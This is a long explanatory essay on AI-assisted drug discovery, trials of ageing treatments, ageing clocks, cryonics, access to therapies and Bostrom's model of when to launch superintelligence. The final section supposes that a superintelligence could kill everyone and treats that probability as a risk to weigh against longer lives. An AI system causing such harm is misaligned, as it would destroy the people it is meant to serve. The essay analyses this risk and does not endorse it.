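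The phase III trial should settle whether the drug works. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a target of 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines over the year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

One drug can't show whether AI chooses successful drugs more often than people do. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023. In phase I, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 52%. In phase II, four of ten succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 29%. But with only ten drugs, the true phase II rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so it may not be higher than the historical rate.

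To pass phase I, a molecule mainly has to be safe and behave as expected in the body, and good chemical design helps with both. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Success there depends on knowledge of human biology, which is where research most needs help. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 88% and changed nothing else, the chance of getting from phase I to approval would rise from 8% to 13%. If it also doubled the phase II success rate, the chance would be about 26%.

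Early signs of success can also disappear. In 2025, Recursion, another company known for using AI, dropped a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm a promising trend from the first year. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib succeeded in two phase III trials in late 2025. But its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how molecules bind, so whether it counts as AI-discovered depends on the definition.

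It can also be hard to tell how much of a discovery AI made. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The two accounts are compatible if Claude contributed a late step. But crediting Claude with the whole discovery would ignore the earlier work and overstate how much AI can speed up biology.

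### How long it takes to test a treatment for ageing

To prove that a treatment extends life, researchers have to wait for some of the people in the trial to die. How long that takes depends on their age and on what the treatment does. In the Gompertz model used earlier, a 70-year-old has about a 1.6% yearly risk of death, and that risk doubles every eight years, so about 9.5% of untreated 70-year-olds would die within five years. The table shows how many people a five-year trial would need, half of them taking a placebo, to have an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

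| Effect of treatment from age 70 | Deaths within five years among treated people | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk of death at once | 4.9% | About 900 |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth at once | 8.6% | About 31,000 |
| Makes the risk double every 16 years instead of eight | 8.5% | About 27,000 |

Despite the common claim, such a trial would therefore not always take decades. If doctors could repair enough damage to halve an old person's risk of dying, a trial of ordinary size could show the benefit in five years. It would be much harder to prove that a drug slowed ageing by half, because the benefit would build up gradually. Trials would also be harder in younger people, because so few of them would die. Even if a treatment halved the risk of death for 40-year-olds, a trial would need about 12,000 of them.

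Five years would be too short to show whether the benefit lasted or whether harm appeared later. A trial in 70-year-olds also would not show what happens to someone who starts treatment at 30 and continues for a century.

*Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways* recommends that trials measure not only deaths but also frailty, physical and mental function, and how long people live without disability. These additional measures change sooner than death rates and matter to patients in themselves. But they still take years to change much in healthy people, so many researchers hope to use a blood test instead.

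### Whether a blood test could stand in for longer life

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers accept in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, regulators approve HIV drugs because they lower the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to see whether fewer patients die. A useful surrogate must predict the outcome and respond to treatment, and treatments that improve it must also improve the outcome.

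Doctors learned the importance of that last requirement from heart drugs. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats. A large trial later compared two of the drugs with a placebo and showed that they increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular beats. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

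Ageing clocks are the leading candidates for measuring ageing. To build one, researchers measure proteins or chemical marks on DNA in blood from thousands of people, then fit a formula that predicts each person's age from the measurements. If the clock predicts an age of 55 for a 60-year-old, that person's age gap is minus five years. A negative gap is supposed to mean that the body is ageing slowly.

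The gap between a clock's estimate and a person's actual age is useful only if it predicts something besides age. As *Aptamer-Based Platforms for Human Aging Biomarkers* points out, a clock that estimated everyone's age perfectly would be useless, because every gap would be zero. Newer clocks avoid this problem by predicting illness, death or the pace of ageing instead of calendar age.

Good evidence shows that aging clocks can predict health. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) describes protein clocks built with data from 43,616 people in Britain and tested on others in China and the United States. People whose organs looked old for their age were more likely to fall ill and die, even after the researchers allowed for known clinical and genetic risks.

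Some treatments also change clock readings. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* (Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues, 2026) applied 16 clocks based on DNA marks to 51 studies of diets, drugs, supplements and other treatments. Nineteen treatments lowered the readings overall, five raised them, and most of the rest had no clear effect. Clocks trained to predict death or the pace of ageing gave the most consistent results. One of them, DunedinPACE, fell significantly in 16 studies and rose in one. Older clocks trained to predict calendar age moved up or down with no clear pattern.

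The results were less encouraging for senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells. In five studies, different clocks moved in opposite directions, and one clock rose in some studies and fell in others. Either the drugs had inconsistent effects or the clocks failed to detect the drugs' effects.

Nobody has shown that treatments which lower the reading on an ageing clock also make people live longer. Sehgal and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how large a change in the reading must be to matter to a patient, and call this a key barrier to using clocks as surrogate endpoints. Some clocks depend partly on signs of inflammation, so an anti-inflammatory drug could lower the reading without affecting the rest of ageing.

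Such readings can be hard to interpret, as the rentosertib results show. In September 2026 Insilico and its academic partners published an analysis of 2,841 blood proteins in 42 patients from the phase IIa trial. They applied six aging clocks to blood taken at the start and after two, four and 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) announced that the clocks "unanimously indicated" a reversal of predicted age.

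The detailed results are less impressive. The researchers could compare the drug with the placebo in 54 ways, using six clocks, three doses and three later dates, and 21 of the comparisons were statistically significant, according to the news site Arab48. Chance would usually produce only two or three at a 5% threshold, but the comparisons are not independent, because they all draw on the same few patients. Hindustan Times' *The evolving science around longevity, and its unknowns* adds that the four clocks trained on age read about three years younger within four weeks at the highest daily dose, while the two trained on risk showed no real change. If protein clocks behave like the DNA clocks that Sehgal and colleagues studied, the two trained on risk are more trustworthy.

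Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, finds the agreement between clocks interesting because they so often disagree, but doesn't consider it proof that the drug slows ageing. All the patients had a severe disease that alters many blood proteins, so a drug that helped their lungs might make their blood look younger without slowing ageing. The researchers tried to rule this out by showing that the dose with the best effect on lung capacity wasn't the one with the largest effect on the clocks. With only about ten patients per group, this difference could easily be chance. The effect on the clocks was also clearest at four weeks, whereas a lasting change in the pace of ageing should become clearer with time.

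In an October commentary, Neil Robertson and Tamir Chandra of the Mayo Clinic discussed how such clocks could be validated, according to the business site Inc. Russia. Researchers would have to follow treated patients for years and compare changes in their clock readings with their later illnesses and deaths. AI could build better clocks from existing blood samples, but validating them would still take years of follow-up.

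### The first reprogramming trial

Partial reprogramming, which tries to make cells younger without erasing their identity, was first given to a patient in 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company, announced on 9 June that it had begun a phase I trial of ER-100, a gene therapy for glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, calls it a landmark trial of cellular reprogramming.

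Doctors inject a disabled virus into the eye to deliver three of the four genes that Takahashi and Yamanaka used. They leave out the fourth because it is strongly linked to cancer, as Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains. Patients then take an antibiotic for several weeks to switch the genes on, according to NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality*. The company running the trial expects about 18 participants. It chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there.

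The trial mainly tests safety, though the researchers will also measure vision. In a newsletter post from late November, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, Griffin (2026) still describes the theory behind the treatment as unproven in people.

If patients see better, that would be important evidence that reprogramming can restore lost function in people. Extending reprogramming to the whole body would be a much larger step. A human eye contains only about a million of the nerve cells that ER-100 is meant to restore. Suppose each treated cell had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a tumour. The risk from treating a million cells would be 0.1%, but treating a trillion cells, still a small part of the body, would cause about 1,000 tumours.

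In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company that Altman has funded, reported using a specialised language model to redesign two of the four proteins used in reprogramming. In laboratory dishes, some stem-cell marker genes were more than fifty times as active with the new proteins as with the natural ones. For one protein, over 30% of the designs tested activated such markers more strongly than the natural version did.

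This is good evidence that AI can speed up design, though the companies reported the results themselves. It doesn't show fifty-fold rejuvenation, because the markers show that cells are turning into stem cells, which is further than doctors want them to go inside a patient. A more powerful protein might work after a shorter exposure, or it might make cells lose their identity more easily. Researchers will have to test which happens in animals and then in people.

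### Whether simulation could replace trials

The waiting would mostly disappear if a computer could predict what a treatment does to a person, as Kurzweil hopes.

Regulators already accept simulation for some purposes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal tests of the software that controls an artificial pancreas. The simulator works because a fairly small set of equations describes how glucose and insulin affect each other, and because researchers had detailed measurements from real people. Companies still had to test the devices on patients.

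Since 2022, American law has let companies use cell tests or computer models instead of animals when they ask to begin human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs. These changes could prevent some failures, since animals often react differently from people, but they could save only months because the stage they affect takes about a year.

Simulation can also make human trials smaller. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method in which a model predicts how each participant would do on a placebo, and the analysis adjusts for the prediction. If the predictions have a correlation r with the real outcomes, the number of people needed falls by a fraction r². With r at 0.5, a trial of 320 people would need only 240, which would shorten recruitment but not the time each participant has to be followed.

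Regulators accept simulations in place of some animal tests or to reduce the number of patients in a trial, but not as a general substitute for human trials of new drugs. The drug rentosertib still has to go through a year-long comparison with a placebo, even though AI chose its target and designed the molecule.

The more ambitious aim is a virtual cell, a model that predicts how a cell will respond to any drug or genetic change. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested seven deep-learning models on experiments in which scientists had altered one or two genes. None predicted the resulting gene activity better than very simple methods. One of those methods predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each alone. Newer models may well do better, because companies and institutes are collecting far more data for them.

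Even an excellent virtual cell could not replace a trial of an ageing treatment. To do that, a model would have to predict how the liver, immune system and brain affect one another over many years, in people with different genes and habits. A superintelligence could learn a great deal from existing medical records, perhaps much more than people have. But nobody has lived for decades after whole-body reprogramming, so there are no records of its long-term effects, and the superintelligence's first predictions about them would need checking.

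### Results that would change minds

The rentosertib trial will probably be the first of these tests to finish. If the drug clearly slows the loss of lung capacity, sceptics should accept that AI can find a new drug target that matters in patients. If it fails, believers will have lost their best example, though a single failure would be normal, since about four in ten phase III trials fail.

The phase II record of AI-discovered drugs will be more informative once there are about 100 results. If more than half succeed, luck could not plausibly explain the improvement over the historical success rate of 29%, although companies might have chosen easier diseases. If about 29 succeed, AI will have made drugs quicker to design without making it much clearer which ones will help patients.

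Researchers need several long trials that record both ageing-clock readings and later illness and deaths. If the treatments that lower a clock's reading the most also prevent the most illness and death, later trials could use that clock and finish in months. Otherwise, trials will have to keep counting illnesses and deaths.

The most persuasive result would be a repair treatment halving deaths among 70-year-olds in a five-year trial. The trial would need only about 900 people and no further progress in AI, but somebody first has to develop a treatment that strong.

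## Who would still be alive, and who would be treated

A treatment for ageing would help only people who were still alive when it arrived, whose bodies could still respond to it, and who could get it. The first condition is the easiest to quantify because governments publish life tables.

### The chance of living long enough

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) calculates how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age if death rates stayed at their 2024 level. 78,082 would reach 70 and 43,776 would reach 85, so a 70-year-old would have a 56% chance of living another 15 years.

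| Age now | Alive in 5 years | Alive in 15 years | Alive in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 97.7% | 89.7% | 62.9% |
| 70 | 89.8% | 56.1% | 2.7% |
| 85 | 59.0% | 4.8% | Almost nil |

The last entry relies on the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates and continues past age 100. Of the 100,000 men and 100,000 women in the table, none reach 113.

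These averages combine groups with very different chances. A 70-year-old woman has a 61% chance of reaching 85, and a man 51%. Asian Americans aged 50 have a 79% chance of reaching 80, while American Indians and Alaska Natives of the same age have about a 50% chance. Ordinary medical progress would improve the figures a little. If death rates at every age were a fifth lower, an average 70-year-old's chance of living 15 more years would rise from 56% to 63%, and the chance of living 30 more from 3% to 6%.

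To see how the other conditions matter, suppose the following. All these numbers are invented.

- Effective treatments have a 5% chance of arriving in 5 years, a 25% chance of arriving in 15 and a 30% chance of arriving in 30. Otherwise they come later or never.
- They work for 80% of people who are under 65 at the time, 60% of those aged 65 to 79, 40% of those in their eighties and 20% of those over 90.
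- Half of the people they would work for can get them.

For a 70-year-old, the chance of successful treatment is then

0.5 × (0.05 × 0.898 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.561 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.027 × 0.2)

or about 4%. The next table shows the result for each age, and how it would change if one obstacle disappeared and the rest stayed.

| Age now | Chance of successful treatment | If nobody died waiting | If it worked at any age | If everyone had access | If it was certain to arrive within 30 years |
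|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23% | 24% | 28% | 45% | 38% |
| 50 | 12% | 16% | 23% | 25% | 21% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| 85 | 0.4% | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The 30-year-old has little risk of dying during the wait, so the main problem is getting access to treatment. That result depends on the figure of one half for access, which is invented.

If 90% of people could get the treatment, the 30-year-old would face a greater risk that it never exists than that they can't get it. At 50, access and whether the body can still respond matter about equally. At 70, dying during the wait and having a body that no longer responds each reduce the chance of benefiting slightly more than lack of access does.

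For the 85-year-old, the risk of dying before treatments arrive outweighs everything else, and no plausible change to the invented numbers would alter that. About 70% of this person's small chance comes from the possibility that treatments arrive within five years, the least likely of the three dates.

The state of the body is the hardest factor to estimate, because its effect depends on whether the treatment repairs damage or only slows it. The strictest limit is damage to the brain, because new neurons could not restore memories that dementia had destroyed.

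### What a year's delay costs

About 63 million people died in 2025, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date. The United Nations' figure for 2024 is 62.4 million, or about 170,000 a day (*World death and birth rate*, Statistics Times, 2024). Annual deaths will grow as the world's population ages, and the UN expects them to reach nearly 123 million by 2100.

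In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the world's 170,000 daily deaths among the harms of going without superintelligence. A treatment for ageing could prevent at most that many. De Grey has estimated that ageing causes about two thirds of deaths, or some 42 million a year. If half of those people could get a treatment and it worked for half of those who got it, a year's delay would mean about 10 million more deaths.

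### Cryonics

Some people hope to be preserved after death until treatments exist. In *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, biologists could already freeze and revive single cells, and Ettinger thought preserving whole bodies was largely a matter of scale.

Ice crystals tear tissue as they grow, and a large organ cools too slowly to prevent them. Cryonics companies therefore replace much of the body's water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that act as antifreeze. With enough of them, tissue vitrifies, meaning it hardens like glass without forming ice.

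Fortune (2024) describes how Tomorrow Biostasis, a company in Berlin, preserves clients' bodies. When a client dies, a team with a specially equipped ambulance starts cooling the body with ice and water. The team pumps in a cryoprotectant and takes the body to Switzerland, where liquid nitrogen keeps it at nearly minus 200 degrees Celsius.

Few people have chosen cryonics, and nobody has ever revived a preserved patient. The comparison site CryoComparisons lists 248 patients at Alcor and 268 at the Cryonics Institute, the two largest American organisations, in early 2025. Together they also had about 3,400 members who planned to be preserved.

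The price of cryonic preservation depends mainly on whether a team stands by before death. CryoComparisons' *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute* gives about $220,000 for Alcor, including standby. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000 to $35,000 without standby, or roughly $88,000 to $128,000 with a team from another company. Most institute members pay through life insurance, according to SevenPonds' *Alternatives To Burial*, so the cost to a healthy young person can be modest.

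The main scientific objection is that nobody has shown that the brain's wiring survives preservation. Water leaves the brain faster than cryoprotectants can enter it, and the brain can lose half its weight. The shrunken tissue is so compressed that researchers can't follow individual nerve fibres under an electron microscope, although the wiring may have survived.

In 2026 Greg Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine published the closest look so far. They vitrified rabbit brains, rewarmed them and washed out some of the cryoprotectant to reverse the shrinkage. This made the neurons look more normal, but washing out more made some of them burst. The team reports that it has since found a way to prevent this.

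Fahy's team also examined small samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before his death, and preservation began three hours after he died. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples showed no ice damage, and partly rehydrated cells regained their usual shapes. But the team examined the rehydrated human tissue only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections between cells are intact. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a detailed review by a supporter of chemical preservation, calls the work a clear step forward but says it doesn't settle whether those connections survive.

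IFLScience also reports that researchers have, for the first time, recovered electrical activity in mouse brain tissue that they had vitrified and rewarmed. But a mouse's brain weighs less than half a gram, and small pieces of tissue are much easier to cool evenly than large ones. Cryopreservation researchers expect the earliest medical benefits to come from storing organs for transplant, according to ATP-Bio's *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking*.

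### Chemical brain preservation

Neuroscientists already have a better way to keep brain structure intact, which is to pump in aldehydes, chemicals that hold proteins in place by binding them together. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation combines this with cold storage. The aldehydes stop decay, so technicians can add cryoprotectants slowly, which avoids most of the shrinkage.

The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prize for large mammals in 2018. The rules required that the wiring of a whole brain remain traceable and be likely to last at least 100 years. Kenneth Hayworth, the foundation's founder, watched the preservation of a pig's brain and sealed the samples so that nobody could swap them. He then imaged randomly chosen regions in three dimensions, and he and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images. This is much stronger evidence than cryonics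 has produced, though it covers only samples of the brain, not every connection.

Aldehydes are poisonous, so nobody could revive a brain preserved with them simply by warming it. Revival would require either molecular repair far beyond present technology or an emulation built from the preserved structure.

Timing is the other difficulty. The prize-winning pig was alive and under anaesthetic when the procedure began, which would be illegal with a person. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, an account by the method's developer, reports that one male donor's brain, preserved 90 minutes after his death, was the best-preserved whole human brain the developer had seen. Hayworth, however, did not think its wiring could be traced. Experiments on rats showed that preservation had to start within about 12 minutes of the heart stopping.

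Nectome, the developer's company, therefore plans to work with terminally ill people who choose a medically assisted death, so that a team can be ready. Its researchers tested this approach on pigs. They completed the surgery in as little as four and a half minutes, and the wiring in their samples appeared traceable. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the results had not yet passed peer review. Because Nectome sells preservation, independent tests matter more than usual. The method excludes people who die suddenly and those who live where assisted death is illegal.

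Both kinds of preservation also need an organisation that lasts. If the yearly chance of a storage failure were 1%, a patient would have a 37% chance of staying preserved for a century. The early record was worse. Several of the first cryonics operations ran out of money and let their patients thaw, and James Bedford, who died in 1967, is the only patient from those first years still in storage.

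Even so, a small chance of revival matters more to older people than to younger ones. A 2% chance would be nearly five times the 85-year-old's 0.4% in the table above, but it would add little to the 30-year-old's 23%. Yet Tomorrow Biostasis's typical customer is a healthy person aged 30 to 40 who works in technology.

### Who would get the treatment

Poorer people can wait years for drugs that richer people already have, as happened with HIV. Combinations of antiretroviral drugs became standard in rich countries in 1996, and American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs, or 2% of those who needed them.

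Price was a large part of the reason people with HIV went untreated. Antiretroviral drugs cost more than $10,000 a year until 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination to aid groups for $350 a year. Lower prices didn't help where governments failed to supply the drugs. Researchers at Harvard estimated that South Africa's delay in providing them led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

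Tuberculosis is a less hopeful precedent. Doctors have been able to cure most cases since the 1950s, with drugs that are now cheap, yet the WHO estimates that the disease killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea uses tuberculosis to argue that longevity escape velocity would not lengthen everyone's life, because people would need access to the most advanced medicine.

Delayed access to a treatment for ageing would be especially harmful. If the treatment reached one country 15 years after another, then at American death rates, 30% of the people who were 65 when it first appeared would die during the delay, as would 95% of those who were 85. Death rates in poor countries are higher.

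The opposing argument is that prices fall. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries, was paying less than $45 per person a year for a standard HIV treatment, and by the end of 2024 about 77% of people with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment. A pill that killed senescent cells could also become cheap and widely used once its patents expired, but treatments made or fitted for each patient probably could not. One such treatment is Lenmeldy, a gene therapy for a rare childhood disease, which went on sale in the United States in 2024 for $4.25 million.

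Governments might also pay for treatment. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle had to choose which patients with kidney failure would receive dialysis, because there were too few machines. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to nearly everyone with the condition. A government that paid for dialysis would find it hard to refuse a treatment that prevented many diseases at once.

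Whether governments would save money is less clear. In a 2013 paper, Dana Goldman and colleagues simulated delayed ageing in the United States and valued the gains at about $7.1 trillion over 50 years, mostly from extra years of healthy life. But public spending rose in the simulation, because more people lived to collect pensions and medical benefits. Raising the eligibility age could offset the increase. The savings argument is therefore strongest if people who stay healthy longer also work longer, which many voters may not accept.

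### Whether people want much longer lives

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about medical treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of these adults, 38% said they would want the treatments themselves and 56% said they would not, but 68% thought most other people would want them. More people expected the treatments to be bad for society (51%) than good (41%). Two thirds agreed that only wealthy people would have access, although 79% thought everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them.

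A more extreme question gave a similar result. In a study published in 2021, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 American adults whether they would take a treatment that let them live forever. A third said yes, 42% said no and the rest were unsure. Younger and older adults did not differ in how willing they were.

Whether people say they want to live to 120 depends on what they imagine. Someone who pictures 40 extra years in a nursing home has good reason to refuse, and surveys other than Pew's find much more interest when the question guarantees good health. People would also rarely have to choose a lifespan. A doctor would offer an 80-year-old a treatment that lowered the risk of cancer and dementia, and the patient could stop taking it later. Many who told Pew that they didn't want to reach 120 would probably accept.

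### Rulers and owners who do not age

Even a dictator who is never overthrown eventually dies. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150, and many people found the prospect alarming.

Rulers can lose power in other ways. If a ruler who did not age had a constant 5% chance each year of losing office to a coup, revolt or election, the expected reign would be 20 years, and only 13% of such rulers would last 40. The danger is that the chance of losing office falls as a ruler removes rivals, and at 1% a year the expected reign is a century.

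Death is also a limited check on dictatorship. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when a dictator dies in office, the regime usually survives. A dictator who lives longer might still be worse than a successor, who could change course.

The worry about wealth is that it compounds. A fortune that grows by 3% a year after tax and spending becomes 19 times larger in a century. Families can already keep fortunes together through trusts, but heirs often divide fortunes, and many governments tax them when the owner dies. If owners stopped dying, governments that wanted the same revenue would have to tax wealth or income instead.

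Something similar happens in science. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died early, their collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to be highly cited. Universities could make room for newcomers by setting fixed terms for senior posts. Some other institutions would need legal changes because they rely on death to create vacancies, such as the US Supreme Court, where justices can stay in office for life.

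## Whether the chance of a much longer life justifies the risk

A superintelligence might cure ageing, but it might also kill everyone first. Whether living people should want to take that risk depends partly on the odds, but also on how much they value years in the distant future and whether the interests of people not yet born count.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom's 2026 working paper compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gains many years of better health. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Critics sometimes compare the race to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom rejects this because refusing to build it, unlike refusing to play, would not keep people safe. They would still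 die, most of them within a few decades.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of all later generations adds nothing to the harm. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that this view is correct, but wanted to find out what it implies.

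He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that everyone will keep a youthful risk of death and so have the 1,400-year life expectancy described earlier. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, because ageing turned out to be too hard to cure, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

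The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, but a gamble can raise life expectancy and still be one that almost nobody would take. With a 96% chance that everyone dies at once, life expectancy is still 56 years, which is more than 40.

### How much the later years are worth

Bostrom adjusts the simple calculation in several ways, first by discounting the future. A person who discounts at 3% a year values a year of life a century from now at about a twentieth of a year today. To that person, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 present years, and 40 more years are worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

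He also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which raises the acceptable risk. Extra years might be worth less to someone who already expects many, which lowers it. The table shows the effect of each change. The last three figures follow from formulas in his appendices.

| What the calculation assumes | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never |
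|---|---|
| Success brings 1,400 years, and every year counts equally | 97% |
| Success brings 60 years, and every year counts equally | 33% |
| Success brings 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| As in the row above, but life after success is twice as good | 72% |
| As in the row above, but extra years have diminishing value | 61% |

When a commenter complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it mainly for illustration. The exact figure matters little once people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even a life of a billion years is worth only slightly more than 33 years valued as highly as the present one.

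The diminishing value of extra years is harder to estimate. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling someone's remaining years then makes them about 1.67 times as valuable, so the person should accept a gamble between doubling them and immediate death if the chance of survival is above 60%. Many people would want much better odds. For someone who insisted on a 90% chance, the power would be about 0.15. Even without discounting, that person should accept a risk of no more than 42% for the chance to live 1,400 years.

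### How long to wait

People can choose to build advanced AI later, rather than now or never. If safety research is making AI less dangerous, it can be worth waiting even when the risk is already low enough to accept.

A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows why. Let P be the risk if the launch happens now. Suppose that research reduces this risk by a share k each year, and that a share m of living people die each year from other causes. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 1 − P to 1 − P + kP, which is a proportional gain of kP/(1 − P). But it also costs a share m of people their chance to benefit. So waiting pays as long as

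kP/(1 − P) > m.

Bostrom sets m, the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average. If P, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, falls by a tenth each year (k = 10%), the benefit of waiting another year equals the harm when P is 20%. If P starts at 50%, it takes about nine years to fall that far, and people should launch then.

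The full model, in which the risk falls continuously and the years spent waiting have some value of their own, gives a wait of 9.4 years. In that time 21% of living people would die from other causes, but the risk of the launch would fall from 50% to 19%. Life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best time to launch, without discounting.

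| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

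A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, people die during the wait for little gain in safety.

The adjustments change these waits less than they change the acceptable risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years, and the diminishing value of extra years then lengthens it to 8.4. Even if life after success were infinitely good, people in this example should wait until the risk fell to about 34%, because they can't enjoy that life if the launch kills them.

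A more serious problem is that Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, so 2.5% of people die every year from the start, which is roughly the yearly risk for an American in their early seventies. But only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, and most people now alive will die much later. With m at 0.8%, under the simplified rule, the best choice is to wait until the risk reaches 7%, which takes about 18 years instead of nine. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

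How long it is best to wait also differs between people. The table below applies the simplified rule to four ages, using the Gompertz formula from the discussion of ageing. It assumes that the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that success would benefit people of all ages equally.

| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 24 years | 4% |
| 50 | About 16 years | 10% |
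| 70 | About 7 years | 23% |
| 85 | About 2 years | 41% |

About half the people in the world are under 31. On these assumptions, most of them should want to wait more than twice as long as Bostrom's average person, even if they care only about themselves.

### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live long enough to see a safer one. He argues that moral views that give extra weight to benefits for the worse off favour an earlier launch. He also points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so their youth isn't a reason to delay.

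Someone could instead hold that the young are worse off, because they have not yet had a full life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. The young would then lose a great deal if a launch failed, and the old would gain little if it succeeded. He says the best time to launch would be significantly later on this view.

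He rejects it, because he thinks people undervalue late life only when they picture illness and loneliness. In a 1998 study he cites, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two thirds would give up a month at most. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. But it concerns a single year, so it doesn't show whether the 900th year of a life is worth as much as the 30th.

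### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause briefly before they deploy it fully. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to help. After a year or so they would have made the easiest improvements, and progress would slow again.

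In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. A risk that starts at 50% is down to 39% when the system arrives. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, to 27%, and at 25% a year for the next year, to 20%. After that it falls more slowly. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 20%, after a pause of 1.3 years.

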